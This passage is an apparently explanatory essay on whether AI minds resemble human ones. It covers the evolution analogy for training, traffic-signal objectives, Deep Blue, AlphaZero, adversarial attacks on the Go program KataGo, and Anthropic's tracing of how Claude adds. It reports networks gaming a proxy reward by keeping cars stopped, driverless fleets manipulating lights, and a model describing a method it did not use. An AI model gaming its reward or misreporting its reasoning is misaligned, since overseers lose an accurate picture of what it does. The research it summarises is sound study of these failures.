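The pretraining objective is also a poor description of what happens inside a network. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares calling an AI a mere predictor of tokens to calling a person doing sums a mere reproduction machine. It cites Anthropic research on how the company's model Claude predicts the end of a line of text. Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on curves that wind through six dimensions, and it compares these quantities by rotating the curves. Lowering L produced this method, but nobody could have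 guessed it from the formula for L.

### Is training like evolution?

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their argument on the gap between what natural selection favoured and what people ended up wanting. They expect AI training to produce wants just as far from what developers intended. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they argue that AI developers act like natural selection rather than like engineers, keeping whatever structures produce the behaviour they want without knowing what those structures are.

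Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, and Pope think that training is more like what a person learns in a lifetime. The two views match the parts up differently:

| In humans | Training as natural selection | Training as lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | The network's weights | The code and settings that developers choose |
| Lifetime learning | At most, what a finished model picks up within a conversation | The adjustment of the weights |
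| What corresponds to the training objective | Reproductive success | The brain's own rewards and prediction errors |

The right-hand column follows *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021). Byrnes argues that engineers take the place of evolution because they write the learning algorithm. He points out that people who wanted to fly studied wings and aerodynamics rather than breeding flying machines over many generations. People likewise invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves.

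Byrnes expected people to build general intelligence as a system that keeps learning while it works on a problem, as a person does. Today's language models fit that picture only partly. Pretraining gave them an ability to learn from the prompt, and no engineer designed the details. Byrnes acknowledged GPT-3 as a possible exception of this kind, but doubted that such learning would be enough by itself.

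The disagreement is partly about how much of the human mind comes from lifetime learning. In his answer to a LessWrong question, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He says that Tooby and Cosmides give lifetime learning a smaller role, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to their view. If most human wants come almost directly from the genome, evolution is a better guide to how an optimisation process produces wants, but childhood may be a better guide if people learn most of their wants from experience.

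Pope's essay, also published as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), is mainly about a feared "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly leap ahead and methods for keeping AI safe stop working. People who expect this often cite how fast humans progressed after a long period of slow evolution. Pope attributes that speed to culture. If a brain makes two small learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. He argues that AI developers are not continually throwing away a similar store of learning during training.

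The essay also argues that we can't infer anything from human wants about how far an AI's goals will stray. A modern person who loves ice cream grew up with it, so Pope would count her and an ancient hunter as separate training runs, not as one trained system in two environments. This is a good objection to a careless version of the analogy. But she inherited the taste for sugar that makes ice cream so rewarding, and that taste came from the hunter's environment.

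Quintin Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other manufacturers have nothing to learn from it once they know the cause. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because we often know how a past event happened and that the present case works differently. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. Pope writes that in other animals, everything a generation learns dies with it, but young songbirds learn their songs from adults, and chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching one another. Human culture may still be different enough to explain the speed of human progress, but humans are not the only animals that pass on what they learn.

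Other comparisons divide the process differently. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives a network its starting abilities before reinforcement learning. Patel objects that evolution supplies a way to acquire knowledge, not the knowledge itself, and Karpathy answers that pretraining supplies both. *Next-Token Predictor* compares evolution to the companies that design AIs, with profit in place of reproduction, and compares token prediction to the brain's constant prediction of what it will sense next.

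*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes that training a model for a particular task is less like natural selection than like breeding animals. Like breeders, developers can notice an unwanted trait and change what they select for. But selecting for one trait can also produce a harmful one. People bred bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. The breathing trouble was easy to notice, but a goal that makes no difference to a network's behaviour in training would not be.

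Both sides could accept that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it. Turner uses evolution to make this point, although his conclusions differ greatly from those of Yudkowsky and Soares. But evolution is weaker evidence for the claim that an AI's wants will be as far from its objective as ours are from reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues noted that early humans could not learn about DNA or work out how their actions affected their genetic success, so they could hardly have made that success their goal. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want from AI, so it can form an accurate idea of its developers' aims, though it may not act on them.

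*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a post by Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. That is a fair criticism of predictions about AIs far more powerful than any that exist, but researchers can test part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument on a small scale. They can train many agents in mazes where the exit is always red, then paint the exit blue, put a red object somewhere else and count how many agents go to each.

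## What would a mind that coordinates a city's traffic be like?

Both people and machines direct traffic, so we can compare them fairly directly. A police officer at a junction has a whole evolved mind, while a machine controller has only what its designers or its training gave it. The controller's objective can be simple enough to write in one line, so we can calculate what it would do instead of imagining it.

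Suppose one system runs every traffic light in a city. Cameras and detectors under the road count the vehicles waiting at each stop line, and phones in the cars show how fast traffic is moving. The system's only action is to choose a phase at each junction. A phase is a set of movements that can safely have a green light together, such as northbound and southbound traffic going straight ahead.

It makes this choice every few seconds. In *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated a grid of 64 junctions with controllers that chose a phase every 6 to 24 seconds. The best interval differed widely between controllers. Deciding more often is not always better, because every change of phase wastes time. In their simulation, each change took three seconds of yellow and two of red in all directions.

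The system's objective is to keep this number as low as possible:

total delay = Σ (actual travel time − travel time on an empty road)

The sum covers every vehicle. If we assume cars either drive at full speed or stand still, total delay is the number of standing cars, added up second by second. Forty cars that stand for 30 seconds add 20 minutes to the total, and so does one car that stands for 20 minutes. Most people would think the second case much worse, but both count equally in the objective.

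### The officer and the controller

After three hours of waving cars through, a police officer is bored. She looks at her watch, reacts more slowly and may miss a cyclist. Boredom is probably useful elsewhere, because it pushes people to stop doing things that no longer benefit them, but it is a nuisance at a junction. The controller makes the same calculation at four in the morning as in the rush hour, and its goal of minimising total delay gives it no reason to switch to something else.

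The officer also feels sympathy. If a driver shouts that his wife is in labour, the officer will probably stop everyone else for him. The controller's detectors register only one more car. Engineers can write a rule that gives ambulances priority, but it won't help this driver.

Even if the main road is busier, a person directing traffic eventually lets the side street go because the drivers there have waited long enough. She and the drivers share a human sense of fairness, and they would start hooting if she ignored them. A measure of total delay doesn't include whose turn it is. Ordinary traffic lights give each street a turn only because engineers programmed them to run through their phases in a fixed order.

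A driver who ignores a traffic officer's raised hand has defied her in public, and she may well keep him waiting the next time he comes past. An automated controller registers a driver who jumps a red light only as a car that left the queue early. If the traffic counts favour his road at the next junction, it gives him a green light there as it would any other driver.

The officer sees one junction from one spot and has to guess what is happening round the corner. The controller has no single vantage point and can receive readings from hundreds of junctions in the same second. One program can coordinate all the junctions without negotiation between them, as it can with networked vehicles.

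But an officer notices things that nobody thought to install a sensor for. Intertraffic's *Why traffic management will always need humans*, a trade article, gives the examples of a burst water main on the school run and an overturned trailer full of pigs. An officer who has never dealt with loose pigs still knows roughly what pigs and drivers will do. The controller might detect only a long queue that won't clear, and keep giving it green lights because it is long. The article also points out that experienced operators know which residential streets can't cope with diverted traffic, and that the public expects somebody to answer for decisions that affect safety. The "always" in the title is a strong claim, since better sensors may help with incidents like these, though they would not settle who is accountable.

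### Max pressure at one junction

A controller does not need anything like an officer's judgement to handle ordinary traffic. One of the best-studied methods, max pressure, uses little more than subtraction. It began as a way to route data through radio networks, and the engineer Pravin Varaiya and others adapted it to traffic lights in 2012 and 2013. For each movement through the junction, the controller calculates

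pressure = discharge rate × (queue upstream − queue downstream)

The discharge rate is how fast cars cross the stop line when the light is green. The upstream queue is the cars waiting to cross the junction, and the downstream queue is the cars already on the road they will enter. If a phase serves several movements, the controller adds their pressures together. If cars from one queue go on to several roads, it weights the queue on each road by the share of cars that usually takes that road. Then it gives green to the phase with the greatest pressure.

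Suppose a main road and a side street meet at a junction and have equal discharge rates, so we only need to compare the queues. The main road has 12 cars waiting and 2 on the stretch beyond, a difference of 10. The side street has 3 waiting and none beyond, a difference of 3, so the main road gets the green light. If there were 10 cars on the stretch beyond the main road's queue, its difference would be only 2 and the side street would get the green light instead. This makes sense because there is little point in sending more cars into a street that is already filling up.

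We can see why this works by squaring every queue and adding up the squares, which makes one long queue count as worse than several short ones. Moving one car forward on the main road changes its queues from 12 and 2 to 11 and 3. The sum of squares falls from 148 to 130, a drop of 18. Moving one car forward on the side street changes 3 and 0 to 2 and 1, and the sum falls from 9 to 5, a drop of 4. In general, the drop for each car is

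2 × (queue upstream − queue downstream) − 2

so moving a car where the difference is greatest reduces congestion most. Varaiya used this measure to prove that max pressure keeps the average queue from growing without limit, as long as some other way of setting the lights could do the same with a little capacity to spare. The proof assumes that streets can hold any number of cars and that fixed shares of drivers turn left and right. In a real city, a full street blocks the junction behind it. Al Asif and colleagues show a case in their simulation where one car couldn't enter a crowded lane and held up everyone behind it, but its phase could still get a high pressure because the neighbouring lanes were fairly empty.

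Each junction needs data only on its own queues and those on the roads leading away from it. A city run this way would have no central controller, just several hundred small computers working independently. Someone who watched the traffic flow smoothly across town might well infer a single mind with a plan, much as viewers of Heider and Simmel's film inferred a jealous man from a moving triangle.

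Max pressure performs well in simulations. In *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015), cars diverted from a motorway joined the normal traffic on a city road. Queues averaged 75 vehicles in total with max pressure and 200 with the baseline fixed-time plan. The trip from one motorway ramp to the other took 475 seconds instead of 650, a 27% reduction. On real streets, Al Asif and colleagues report a trial in which a version based on travel times reduced them by 4%. The roads and the versions of max pressure were different, so the gap between these results doesn't measure how much simulations overestimate the benefit. The trial also compared max pressure with a fixed-time plan that engineers had optimised, which is hard to beat.

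### The car that never gets a green light

Now suppose that a single car is waiting on the side street and the roads beyond the junction are always clear. The controller decides every 10 seconds which road gets a green light, and up to five cars can leave either road in that time. Four more cars arrive on the main road in each interval. The main road gets the green light at every decision because its pressure is 4 and the side street's is 1. Its four cars leave, and four others replace them. The driver on the side street could wait all afternoon, since waiting longer doesn't increase the pressure on that side.

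The method is working exactly as Varaiya proved it would. There are never more than about five cars at the junction, so the queues are well under control. But the proof covers only average queues and doesn't limit how long any particular car waits, so a driver might start to feel that the light has something against him.

The objective also doesn't require the endless wait. If the controller gave the side street one interval, the main road would have eight cars waiting at the next decision instead of four. With the green back, the main road could clear only one more car per interval than arrived, so its queue would fall to seven, six, five and then four. That adds 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 car-intervals of waiting, or 100 seconds. Holding the lone car adds 10 seconds per interval for as long as the main road stays busy. A controller that minimised total delay and had a forecast of a busy afternoon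 would therefore let the car go at once. Max pressure doesn't, because it compares only the current queues.

However, if five cars arrived on the main road in every interval, the road would have no spare capacity. Letting the lone driver through would then leave five extra cars waiting at every decision until the rush ended, adding 50 seconds of delay per interval. That is five times the delay he faces, so even a system that minimised total delay perfectly would leave him waiting. Somebody has to change the objective or add a rule to prevent this.

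Engineers have built some versions that run through the phases in a fixed order and give each a minimum green time, and others that limit how long any phase can go without a green light. Another version adds up how long the waiting cars have been delayed since they entered the road. If the four cars on the main road have waited an average of 5 seconds each, their total delay is 20 seconds, so the lone car gets its green light at the next decision after it has waited longer than that. However, Al Asif and colleagues conclude that controllers free to choose any phase generally move traffic more efficiently than those that follow a fixed order.

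The original formula also has no term for pedestrians, so fifty people waiting at a crossing add no pressure. One later version gives pedestrians a green signal once they have waited for a set time. In simulations, a shorter limit greatly reduced pedestrian delay but made vehicles wait longer. Another version multiplies the pressure on each road by the average number of people in the vehicles waiting there. Suppose the three vehicles on the side street in the first example are two cars with one person each and a bus with 38. They average about 13.3 people each, so the side street now scores 3 × 13.3 ≈ 40, against 10 for a main road full of solo drivers. The side street scores higher because an engineer added a multiplier, though an onlooker might think the lights had become considerate towards bus passengers.

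### A shortcut that makes everyone late

So far the system has controlled only the lights. If it could also choose routes, it would face a problem that the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End by one of two routes. On the route through A, the first road takes as many minutes as there are cars on it divided by 100, and the second road always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, with 2,000 on each route, because then everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes and nobody can save time by switching.

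The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it goes from Start to A in 20 minutes, crosses to B and reaches End in another 20, which saves him 25 minutes. The others soon copy him, and once all 4,000 use the link, each of the two roads that slow down with traffic takes 40 minutes, so the journey takes 80. A driver who went back to his old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody switches back. The new road has made everyone's journey 15 minutes longer, even though every driver chose sensibly.

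A system that minimised total time would use the link sparingly. Let x be the number of drivers it sends over the link, and let it divide the rest equally between the two old routes. Each of the roads that slow down then carries x + (4,000 − x)/2 = 2,000 + x/2 cars and takes 20 + x/200 minutes. Drivers who use the link travel on both of these roads, and the others travel on one of them and on a 45-minute road:

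time over the link = 40 + x/100

time by an old route = 65 + x/200

total time = x(40 + x/100) + (4,000 − x)(65 + x/200) = 260,000 − 5x + x²/200

The total is lowest at x = 500, where its slope, −5 + x/100, is zero. The system therefore sends 500 drivers over the link, where the trip takes 45 minutes, and 3,500 by the old routes, where it takes 67.5. The average is about 64.7 minutes, slightly less than the 65 minutes before the link opened.

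That improvement averages less than 20 seconds per driver, but 500 drivers save 20 minutes each, or 10,000 minutes in all, while the other 3,500 lose 2.5 minutes each, or 8,750 minutes. Many city councils would rather close the link and let everyone take 65 minutes. The system would also close the link if its objective were to shorten the longest journey instead of the total, because every driver it sends over the link makes the old routes slower.

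People would also quickly think of taking turns. If each driver used the link one day in eight, everybody would average 64.7 minutes. The total travel time is the same whether the 500 change daily or are the same people every morning for years, so minimising it gives no reason to rotate them. The system would rotate them if it had to minimise the largest total time that any driver spends over eight days. That maximum is 517.5 minutes with rotation, 520 with the link closed, and 540 without rotation, for a driver who never uses the link. The system can be made as fair as anyone likes, but somebody has to define fairness and write it into the objective.

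The system would also need a way to make drivers follow its plan. Anyone it sends by an old route can see that the link is 22.5 minutes faster. If it only gave advice, drivers would ignore the advice until every trip took 80 minutes again, so it would need a barrier, a toll or cars that it controls itself. c:o/re's *… should be about the people*, an account of a lecture by the computer scientist Ana Bazzan, reports her view that it isn't useful to broadcast the same traffic information to everyone. In Braess's network, telling all 4,000 drivers that the link is quick would lead them all to take it, which would slow it down.

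### Objectives that look right

Total delay obviously leaves out fairness, but other gaps in a measure are harder to notice until a system exploits them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving, and a network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the acceleration of the rest. The true goal was to keep journeys short and driving smooth, but the network's reward depended on the cars' average speed, which sounds similar, instead of their journey times. Small networks learned to merge and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road.

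Some invented numbers show why stopping raised the score, which was the average speed of all the cars. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one wants to join. If it merges, all 20 slow down to 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 continue at 25, and the average over all 20 is 23.75. Stopping therefore scores higher, even though one car never arrives. A human driver would hardly think of this, because she is trying to get somewhere, while the network was only maximising the score.

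Pan and colleagues tried nine such substitute objectives on four tasks, including managing an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic and playing a video game. With five of the nine, more capable systems did worse on the true goal, and in four of these five the decline came suddenly, at a certain network size. The slip road is the most blatant case, and the only one in which the substitute and the true goal tended to move in opposite directions, so a careful designer might have spotted the trouble in advance. In the others, the two usually rose and fell together, but the system still found ways to raise the substitute at the expense of the true goal. Pan and colleagues also tested several automatic methods of detecting the bad behaviour, and each did little better than guessing on at least one task. These were small simulations, so they show how such failures can arise but not how common they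 are in practice.

Total delay has a similar loophole. If the system counts delay only after a car enters the city, it can improve its score by holding traffic at the boundary. Al Asif and colleagues describe Green-Pressure, a 2025 version of max pressure that aims to cut pollution. It gives lorries and buses more weight than cars because they pollute more when they stop and start. In simulations it reduced both emissions and travel time. But its developers pointed out that giving polluting vehicles better service could encourage their use in the long run.

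Vehicles may also have their own objectives. Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, modelled what privately owned driverless cars would do while their owners were at work, TechCentral reported in 2019. A car could park, which cost about 47 US dollars for eight hours in central Sydney, drive home, or keep moving. Moving is cheapest at low speed, so a car programmed to save money would look for a traffic jam. Millard-Ball calculated that driving slowly in congestion created by the cars themselves would cost as little as 29 cents an hour per car in San Francisco, and that cruising would be the cheapest choice for 40% of trips to the city centre. Fewer than 4,000 such cars could slow some streets to about 1.6 kilometres per hour.

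People hate traffic jams because they are tedious and make people late. An empty car has no such reason to avoid them, so anyone who imagined themselves at the wheel would predict the opposite of what it would do. Its behaviour also depends on who owns it and what the owner pays. Today's driverless cars mostly belong to taxi companies, which want them to find passengers, and Millard-Ball expected shared fleets to reduce empty cruising without eliminating it. Cities could also make parking cheaper than cruising, but they would then lose a way to discourage people from driving into the centre.

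A fleet might even learn to manipulate the traffic lights. *COeXISTENCE*, Kucharski's slides for a research project on how machines and people will share city streets, describes a hypothetical scenario in which cooperating cars manipulate lights that respond to demand. The cars get more green time, while human drivers queue for longer. At the junction with pressures of 10 and 3, only eight extra cars on the side street would turn the light green there.

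### What cities use now

Few real traffic systems can do nearly as much as the imaginary one. Some lights run on fixed schedules, and others respond to detectors at their own junction. According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, only 4 or 5% of traffic signals in the United States adapt to traffic across several junctions, partly because the most widely used systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per junction.

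SCOOT and SCATS, the classic examples of such systems, are decades old. They collect readings from detectors across a network, adjust the timings of many junctions together and send the new settings to each, so a failure at the centre can upset the coordination of a large area. Surtrac, which began in Pittsburgh, and City Brain, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed for Hangzhou, also adjust signals to live traffic. Researchers often use SCOOT and SCATS as benchmarks. In the simulations of *GuideLight* (2024), a controller trained by reinforcement learning wasted less green time than SCATS, but its developers ran the test themselves. The controller's reward penalised uneven use of green time across phases, so here too somebody had to put balance into the objective.

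Google's Green Light suggests small changes to the timing of traffic lights, which city engineers can accept or reject. It uses the movements of phones with Google Maps to work out when the lights at a junction change and where cars keep stopping. *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (Axios, 2025) reports that engineers in Boston kept one light green for seven seconds longer and another nearby for three seconds longer.

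Google (2025) says early figures from the project, then running in 18 cities, suggest it could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%. Those are best-case figures. Boston provides better evidence because the city had INRIX, a traffic data company, evaluate the changes. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that, at the newly retimed junctions, delay fell by 13.5% on average and unnecessary stops by 20%. The announcement doesn't compare these junctions with similar ones that the city left alone. Boston's engineers also retimed 81 signals by traditional methods that year and made more than 1,000 live adjustments a month, so their work may explain some of the improvement.

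The results also depend heavily on how bad the lights were before. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, tested a similar tool in the town of Birmingham, Michigan, and found that it cut time spent at junctions by up to 20% and stops by up to 30%. He told Scientific American that he doesn't give these numbers much weight, because the town's lights ran on fixed schedules based on old traffic counts. Most of the 70 junctions behind Google's early figures had no adaptive system either. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* reports that Vancouver began a trial in July 2026 that will run until the end of 2027, which may add to the evidence.

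Green Light's only aim so far has been to make private vehicles stop less often, and Google chose test junctions without complications such as bus lanes and busy pedestrian crossings. In Manchester, engineers often ignored its suggestions because they had deliberately set the lights to help buses or to keep commuters out of residential areas. Judged only by how often cars stop, those lights were badly timed. Seattle undid one change because it brought no overall benefit. Aleksandar Stevanovic, an engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, says that traffic managers can have five different goals within an hour. He also warns that the more a city favours cars over other transport, the more people will drive. A system could therefore cut each car's delay and still leave the city with more traffic.

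### How far the example goes

The effect of an objective is easy to see in a traffic controller because the controller does little besides pursue it. The max pressure algorithm has no concept of a car or of itself, so it has no basis for resisting being switched off. Like a pocket calculator, it does a person's job without a person's motives, but machines with broader abilities may need more human traits.

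Even a narrow system has to take account of people, because drivers react to what it does. If it gives one road more green time, drivers switch to that road, and the timings no longer suit the traffic. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) studies this in a 60-day simulation of central Denver, in which the timings at 28 junctions change from day to day while drivers look for better routes every minute and the demand for journeys shifts in response. Al Asif and colleagues describe a small theoretical network in which taking account of the queue downstream, normally one of the strengths of max pressure signal control, increased delays once drivers could choose their routes.

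A good controller for a city of human drivers needs a model of their impatience, their habits and their temptation to take shortcuts. It can have this model without being impatient itself, just as a fisherman can know what attracts trout without wanting to eat flies. But its behaviour will partly reflect human psychology, so a controller with the same objective might behave quite differently in a city of driverless cars.

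The comparison changes more if engineers build the controller on a language model. Such a system would have learned about ambulances, funerals, school runs and loose animals from human writing before it received any detector readings. It could understand a message from the man whose wife is in labour. It might let the lone car go after two minutes because people who write about traffic tend to think two minutes is long enough, even if nobody had put that into its objective. It might also favour whichever driver sent the most upsetting message, a weakness it would share with the officer but not with max pressure.

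## Do machines that match people solve problems the way people do?

In 1989, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, said that no machine would ever beat him and that no program would surpass human intelligence. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* quotes him as including intuition and imagination in intelligence.

On 10 February 1996, Garry Kasparov lost the first game of a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. During the game, the machine, playing White, pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and said he might have played it himself. It broke up his pawns and opened the board. He saw no forced way for White to win the pawn back, but his instincts told him that White probably would, and would have a better position too. He had thought that computers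 couldn't detect advantages of that kind, because they judged positions mainly by counting pieces.

Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue could examine more than 100 million positions a second and had given up a pawn after calculating that it would win it back six moves later. A human player would have risked the pawn on a hunch, but Deep Blue's calculation involved no sacrifice.

Programs of this type try each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on for as long as time allows. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* explains that they then use a formula to score the positions they reach. Suppose the formula only counts pieces. A program that looked one move ahead would score the pawn sacrifice as a loss of one pawn and reject it. With the same formula, a program that looked six moves ahead would score it as no loss, reaching by search a judgment that a human player reaches through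 a feeling for pawn structure.

Deep Blue can't literally have calculated every possible move up to that point, though Kasparov wrote that it had. A player usually has about 35 legal moves, so six moves by each side can be played in 35¹² ways, or about 3.4 billion billion. At 100 million a second, checking them all would take over a thousand years. But once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. In the best case this leaves about 2 × 35⁶ lines, or 3.7 billion, which would take 37 seconds. People also skip nearly all the possibilities, but they do it mostly by recognising familiar patterns, and they examine far fewer lines than a program does.

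Later in the same game, while its king was under fierce attack, Deep Blue spent two moves chasing a stray pawn. The Washington Examiner reported that experts were aghast, because no human player would have dared to do this. The same search had produced the earlier "extremely human" move, which would have given an observer little reason to expect the pawn chase.

Kasparov was reassured once he knew how the machine worked. He changed the order of moves in a well-known opening, so Deep Blue could not use its stored games properly, and he avoided giving it anything definite to calculate towards. According to TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?*, he won three of the remaining games and drew two. An improved Deep Blue beat him by 3.5 to 2.5 the next year, although Chabris notes in *Brave New Chess World* that the world title was not at stake.

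In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov asked whether artificial intelligence has to copy human thinking or whether we should judge it by the end result. The answer depends on what we want to know. We can judge who plays better chess from results alone. To predict how a player will respond to an unusual opening, we also need to know something about its method, and a good move is weak evidence of what that method is.

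Deep Blue did not play entirely unlike a human, since experts had put a good deal of human chess knowledge into its scoring formula. Kasparov was wrong to think that a player without human intuition could not beat him, but he was partly right about intuition. Yudkowsky and Soares note that leading programs such as Stockfish now combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions without searching ahead, and that they play worse if either part is removed.

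### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search explores the most promising sequences of moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in the network that human players didn't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

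When the network processes a chess position, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that at each step

v · (activity in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activity in the worse line)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If the activity is (3, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 6, 2) in the worse one, for example, the weights (1, 0, −1) give 2 for the first and 0 for the second. The weights therefore pick out something that the preferred line has more of. Many lists of weights satisfy the condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which usually leaves most of the weights at zero.

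Schut and colleagues tried to teach each of these candidates to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in the relevant positions. They kept only the candidates it could learn, which removed 97.6% of them. They also dropped candidates that they could describe as well in terms of human games as in terms of AlphaZero's own.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each tried puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterwards. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

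In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, where it tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. If Black's pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

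The study had only four players and no comparison group, so the improvement may have other causes. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It does suggest that people can learn some of what a machine has discovered by a very different route.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently did not learn. AlphaZero was a pawn down but played to gain space rather than win the pawn back. The grandmaster found the right move in one such puzzle before the lesson, but in another puzzle afterwards he rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could try to keep the extra pawn. Other players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else.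 Any grandmaster understands space and extra pawns, so the player and the program differed here in how much weight they gave them.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it, and this program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The program lost even to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to misjudge whether a large group of stones was safe. Human experts have since learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

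More calculation did not solve the problem. The opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three remedies. One, which KataGo's developer had already begun to use, was to include positions from the attack in the program's training. The resulting networks defended well against the original opponent, but Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents that used variants of the same strategy. One won 56% of its games against the strongest network of May 2024, even when that network searched deeply.

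The researchers also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers in most games, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of its games against it when the defender searched a moderate amount. Finally, they built a Go program around a different kind of network, and it had the same weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other superhuman programs that the strategy defeats, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the flaw comes from self-play, because a program that practises only against itself never meets an opponent who exploits what it fails to notice.

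Beginners can easily learn to defend against the strategy once somebody explains it. KataGo trained on many examples of it but still didn't learn a rule that covered the variants. So it must evaluate the safety of stones differently from people, although nobody would have guessed this from its ordinary games.

However, the comparison is a little unfair to the programs, because the attackers could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of KataGo and consult its network while choosing their moves. Nobody can do that to a grandmaster. Grandmasters might have blind spots too, and they would probably change tactics after a few strange defeats. Tseng and colleagues did not test any network newer than May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

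### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add numbers like 36 and 59 in columns. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1. Then they add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this sum when it answers immediately. They built a substitute for parts of the network from components that are easier to interpret. One component might respond to numbers near 36, for example, and another to numbers that end in 6. They traced which components affected which others, then suppressed some of the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its answer changed as they expected.

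The model used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the paths gives the answer without any step that carries the 1.

Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so this method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the right answer. If the estimate had been 89, the model would have answered 85, the nearest number ending in 5, and been wrong by ten. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so a machine and a person can make the same mistake for different reasons.

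Sums that require no carrying could tell the two methods apart. A child adding 36 and 52 can't go wrong by forgetting to carry, but a solver that relies on an estimate could still miss the correct answer, 88. If the estimate was 82, the nearest number ending in 8 would be 78. A solver that often missed by ten on sums like this would probably not be using the column method.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the columns and carrying the 1. It had learned from human text how people explain addition, but training had separately produced its method for getting the answer. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for making its explanation match its method. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory instead of reporting what went on in their minds.

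The tracing method has serious limits. The substitute only approximates the original network, and the researchers said they got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The finding also concerns an older model that answered without writing out its steps. A model that writes out the columns and uses the carried 1 it has just written is using the school method, however the network produces each digit.

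People don't all add in columns, either. To find 36 + 59, many adults would add 36 and 60 and take away 1, which also starts with a round number. The model's method differs from the one it described, but people don't share a single method for it to match.

### Can we rank minds on a single scale?

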